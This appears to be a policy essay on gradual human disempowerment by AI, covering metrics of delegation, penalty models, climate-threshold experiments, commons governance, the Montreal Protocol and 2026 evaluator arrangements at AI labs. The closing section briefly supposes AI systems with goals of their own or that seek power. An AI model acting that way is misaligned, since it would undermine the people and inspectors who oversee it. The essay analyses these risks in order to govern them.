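Kulveit and colleagues propose AI's share of GDP as one measure. If it rose quickly while labour's share fell, employers and governments would probably be growing less dependent on people, which is how implicit alignment weakens. Falling prices could hide this. If AI did ten times as much work but each task cost 95 percent less, total spending on AI would halve, and AI's measured share of GDP might fall even as workers lost most of their bargaining power. Statisticians would also have to decide how to count an accountant who leaves nine tenths of her work to AI and still draws a full salary. A high share wouldn't prove that people had lost control, since voters might still decide how the systems were used.

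Kulveit and colleagues also want to track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. This measures delegation more directly, but it is hard to define. If an AI system cuts a list of 200 suppliers to three and a manager picks one of them, the company can report that a human made the decision. A researcher could count how often managers reject the AI's advice, but a low number might mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. To help tell which, the researcher could insert some bad recommendations and see how many the managers catch. Airports test their security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage.

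The third measure is how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. A political scientist could compare opinion polls with the laws that parliament passes over the next few years. If the connection weakened, voters would be losing influence even though elections continued. But this measure would fail if AI shaped public opinion. A government that used AI to talk voters into its plans would seem responsive, because policy and opinion would agree. The researcher would need to find out whether policy or opinion had changed first, and why.

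None of these measures shows whether people could take a function back from AI. The most direct way to find out is to try. A hospital could run its wards without AI for a week each year and record how many operations it had to postpone. If the number rose from 5 to 50 over several years, the hospital would know it was becoming dependent on AI, whatever had happened to AI's share of GDP.

### How large a penalty has to be

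In the delegation model, delegating raises an actor's own payoff by *g* − ℓ, the gain minus the harm it does to itself. Now suppose that the actors have agreed not to delegate. Inspectors catch each breach with probability *p*, and the offender pays a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *pF*, so a self-interested actor keeps the agreement if:

*pF* > *g* − ℓ

With *g* = 3 and ℓ = 2, breaking the agreement is worth 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of breaches, *p* is 0.25 and the penalty must be more than 4. If they catch only one breach in twenty, the penalty must be more than 20, which may be more than a company can pay or a state will accept. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty above about 1.1 is enough.

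The penalty needed also depends on what the actor believes about the harm. An actor that wrongly believes ℓ is 1 thinks cheating is worth 2, so with the same inspectors the penalty has to be more than 8. Better information would halve the penalty needed.

Inspectors also make mistakes. In her book *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes a similar game about herders who share a pasture. *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* explains that a fine stops the herders from overgrazing if the authorities never err. If the authorities sometimes miss offenders and fine innocent people, the incentive to overgraze can return.

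In the delegation model, let *q* be the chance that inspectors wrongly penalise an actor that has kept the agreement. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty only from *q* to *p*, so the penalty *F* must be more than (*g* − ℓ)/(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 0.25 and *q* at 0.15, *F* has to be more than 10. But honest actors would then lose more than 1.5 each on average to wrongful penalties, which is more than the 1 each would lose if both delegated. With these payoffs, and if neither actor receives the other's fines, an agreement is worth having only if *q* is less than half of *p*. A treaty on AI would therefore need inspectors who could tell a real breach from an innocent software update.

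### Why each kind of monitoring needs the other

**Better information can persuade people to accept a binding rule, but getting that information may itself require a binding rule.** Actors who underestimate the harm may refuse to sign an agreement, and the figures that would change their minds may not exist until a law requires them, because companies have little reason to reveal how much they delegate to AI.

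The two kinds of monitoring also help people interpret each other's results:

| | Human influence is falling | Human influence is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Most parties keep the rule** | The rule is too weak or covers the wrong activities | The rule may be working, or the danger may have been smaller than people thought |
| **Many parties break the rule** | Better enforcement may help before anyone rewrites the rule | The rule may be unnecessary, or the harm may come later |

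A government that measured only compliance could think it had solved the problem because every bank employed the required number of loan officers. If it measured only influence, it might abandon a good rule that nobody had enforced.

However, using the same figure for both purposes is risky. Police departments distorted their crime statistics once careers depended on them, and companies would have a similar reason to distort any measure of delegation that could get them fined. An independent statistics office could reduce this problem by surveying a random sample of companies and keeping their answers from the inspectors.

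### When nobody knows where the danger begins

If crossing a known line would bring disaster on everyone, fear of crossing it can replace a penalty. In a 2013 paper on climate treaties, the economist Scott Barrett describes this as nature herself enforcing the agreement. His experiments with Astrid Dannenberg show how precisely people have to know where the line is for this to work.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The students first announced non-binding targets and pledges, then all chose at the same time how many chips to buy. In one version, they knew that the group needed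 150 chips to avoid the loss. In the others, a computer picked the number at random from a range centred on 150 after they had chosen.

| Chips needed | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145–155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | 10 | None avoided it |
| 135–165 | 10 | None avoided it |
| 100–200 | 10 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the others had none |

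Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip can lower the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. Each student wants to do her share as long as the others do theirs if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, but she is in a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

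Their 2012 experiment compared the first and last of these conditions. Groups had about an 85 percent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold and almost no chance when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a version of the experiment with no threshold, which may be the closest match to gradual disempowerment. Each chip still helped everyone a little, but no disaster followed if the group bought too few. Full cooperation would have meant 100 chips per group, but the groups bought 49 on average. Groups with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 bought 77, and those with a known threshold of 150 bought 151. (The results for those two conditions match the other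 2014 paper exactly, so they probably come from the same groups.) Only 33 percent of students with no threshold, and 18 percent of those with an uncertain one, bought as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 98 percent of those who knew the threshold.

A warning that arrives partway through may help less. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each had $40 and could put up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund fell short of the threshold, they lost 90 percent of the money they had kept. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

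Other groups began with the same wide range but received an unexpected warning in round six. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not improve their chance of success, which was 38 percent. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 percent, though this difference could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups that received the second warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe. These groups gave slightly more than $120 on average, and another $2 per person would have removed most of the remaining risk.

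These experiments don't transfer directly to AI. The players were mostly students with equal stakes, who knew exactly how much they would lose in a disaster and could not profit from it. They also knew what to measure, whereas nobody knows whether a point of no return for human influence should be measured in jobs, decisions or something else, let alone where it lies to within 10 percent. Measures of human influence are therefore unlikely to be precise enough to make restraint self-enforcing. But the groups with no threshold still contributed about half of what full cooperation required, although theory predicted they would contribute nothing. Some countries and companies may therefore hold back on AI without the threat of a penalty, although turning down a profitable technology is much harder than buying a few cheap chips in an experiment.

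Governments could also agree on limits themselves, such as that no AI system may dismiss a judge or order an attack, and penalize any breach. These limits would be partly arbitrary but clear to everyone.

### Communities that watch themselves

Ostrom (1990) studied communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had shared meadows, forests or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. She chose these communities because they had lasted, so they show what successful communities have in common but not how often communities succeed.

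In these communities, the users did most of the monitoring themselves or hired guards who answered to them. Good rules often meant that monitoring took almost no extra effort. When farmers took turns with irrigation water, the next in line waited nearby and could see whether the first one ran over time. In a Philippine federation of irrigation groups, members had to do an average of 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous work a year, and about 94 percent of them turned up on a typical day.

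Penalties for a first offence were surprisingly low. Ostrom explains this with "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she takes from the political scientist Margaret Levi. People choose to follow a rule if they believe it works and others are following it too, but they know they could be punished if they don't. A small fine reminds an offender of the rule and reassures him that his neighbours would be caught if they cheated. Repeat offenders face heavier penalties, up to banishment. In the delegation model, these communities have a high *p*, so they can manage with a low *F*. Losing his reputation adds to an offender's penalty.

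The monitors checked both the resource and each other. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a later version of Ostrom's principles, lists both tasks under monitoring.

AI companies and states lack many of the advantages these farmers had. The farmers had similar wealth and skills, expected their grandchildren to work the same land, and could see a neighbour open a water gate. A company can't see how much its rival has automated, and new competitors keep entering the market. In the chapter *Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities*, Ostrom describes Sri Lankan fishers who devised a system for taking turns but couldn't keep newcomers out. The system still shared the risk fairly, but there were too many boats and profits steadily fell.

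California's groundwater is a closer comparison, because its users included hundreds of cities and companies of very different sizes. *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* describes how the law gave users rights according to how much they had pumped, so lawyers advised everyone to pump as much as possible. In one basin, the city of Pasadena sued the other users. The case established that pumping exceeded what rain replaced by 38 percent. Nobody could predict who would lose most if the judge divided up the water, and within six months all but two of the 32 parties had agreed to share the cuts. In a neighbouring basin with almost 500 parties, even an interim agreement took two years and the threat of a court ruling, and the case took 16 years to reach trial.

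The measurements showed the users how large the problem was, and the court gave them a reason to settle. A national government could play the same role for its own companies, but no court can impose a settlement on the United States and China.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have sometimes built enforcement into a treaty without a court above them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg consider these trade restrictions a good example of the enforcement that countries need when they can't rely on fear of crossing a threshold.

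Trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where countries want to join if enough others do. Suppose the delegation model has ten countries, each of which gains 1 by delegating outside the agreement. If members and outsiders stop trading, each country loses 0.25 for every partner it stops trading with. When only three of the other nine countries have joined, a country would lose trade with six partners by joining and only three by staying out, so it stays out. When seven have joined, it would lose 1.75 by staying out and 0.50 by joining. The difference of 1.25 exceeds the gain from delegating, so it joins. The hard part is getting the first seven to join. The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

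Measurement also helped to enforce the treaty by revealing a breach that official reports had missed. In 2018, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

Trade penalties are harder to apply to AI than to ozone-destroying gases. A few chemical companies made most of those gases, substitutes became available, and anyone with the right instruments could detect the gases in the air. Delegation to AI happens inside millions of organisations, where outsiders can't detect it in the same way. A bank in a country with strict AI rules could also use a system that runs abroad. Trade penalties might work for specialised chips or the most advanced models, where there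 are few suppliers and customs officers have something to inspect. They would do much less to stop companies from letting ordinary AI systems run their purchasing departments.

### Acting before the need is obvious

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they can't foresee why they would need to. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change has become slow and expensive.

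Gradual disempowerment is an extreme case, because the people who would make the change may also be losing the power to make it. More measurement doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that the best way to reduce uncertainty about a threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

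The order of the work therefore matters. Suppose people have ten years before the loss becomes permanent, and need six to develop a convincing measure and five to negotiate an agreement. If they wait for the measure before they start negotiating, they will finish a year late. Doing both at once would leave them four years.

Negotiating early means asking people to accept limits before they are convinced, but an agreement can make the limits conditional. For example, countries could agree now that every member must restore human decision-making in its courts and benefits offices if independent surveys find that officials reject fewer than 1 percent of planted errors in AI recommendations. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have less reason to refuse, because it would expect the clause never to apply, while a worried government would get protection if its fears came true.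 The clause needs a measure that both governments trust and neither can easily manipulate, and a penalty for countries that ignore the result. It would also have to take effect while members still had enough trained judges and officials to make the decisions themselves.

Some precautions are worth taking even without an agreement. For example, a country could keep training people to do jobs that AI could do. This would be expensive insurance, but it wouldn't depend on anyone agreeing about when the danger begins.

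### What companies and governments are doing in 2026

The most developed effort is at Anthropic, which has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access to the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

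Embedded evaluators mainly monitor compliance. Amodei's essay calling for slower progress describes them as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the essay in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but rejects the comparison, because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has over it. He also thinks METR is too small and too close to the company, and points out that it works in a shared research centre with some staff from AI companies.

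In the delegation model, the evaluators raise *p* but add no formal penalty. Anthropic could still lose customers or investors through bad publicity, so *F* isn't zero. Apollo Research also evaluates AI models, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the arrangement but warns that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

OpenAI's experience shows how fragile voluntary promises can be. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give evaluators employee-level access too. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

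Even excellent evaluators inside every AI company would leave most of gradual disempowerment unmonitored. They can examine how a company trains and tests its models, but they can't see whether a ministry in another country has stopped reading its citizens' appeals.

Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks could help each government learn whether the other would prefer joint restraint, which matters if both are delegating mainly out of fear. But talks alone don't let either side inspect or penalise the other.

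In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The compact would combine disclosure with some monitoring of compliance. Whether it becomes binding coordination depends on what happens to a country that fails a check.

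### What better technical alignment would change

Getting AI systems to do what people intend would help under both assumptions. If people are missing the decline, they need honest AI advisers and AI analysts that don't tamper with the figures. If they are trapped by competition, they need a way to check that rivals are keeping an agreement without exposing every secret. An AI inspector could read a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then delete its copy. Neither side would accept this if it suspected that the inspector had goals of its own.

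Alignment matters most in the scenarios where AI systems seek power. Preventing such systems would remove Christiano's main reason for thinking the loss would be permanent.

Alignment would do much less to reduce the pressure to delegate, since an honest adviser may still tell a company to automate before its rivals do. It could even increase the pressure, because companies would delegate more readily to systems they trusted. Suppose better alignment raises the gain from delegating in the delegation model from 3 to 3.5 but leaves the loss of human influence at 2. The net gain from breaking an agreement would then rise from 1 to 1.5. If inspectors catch a quarter of breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter a breach, up from 4.
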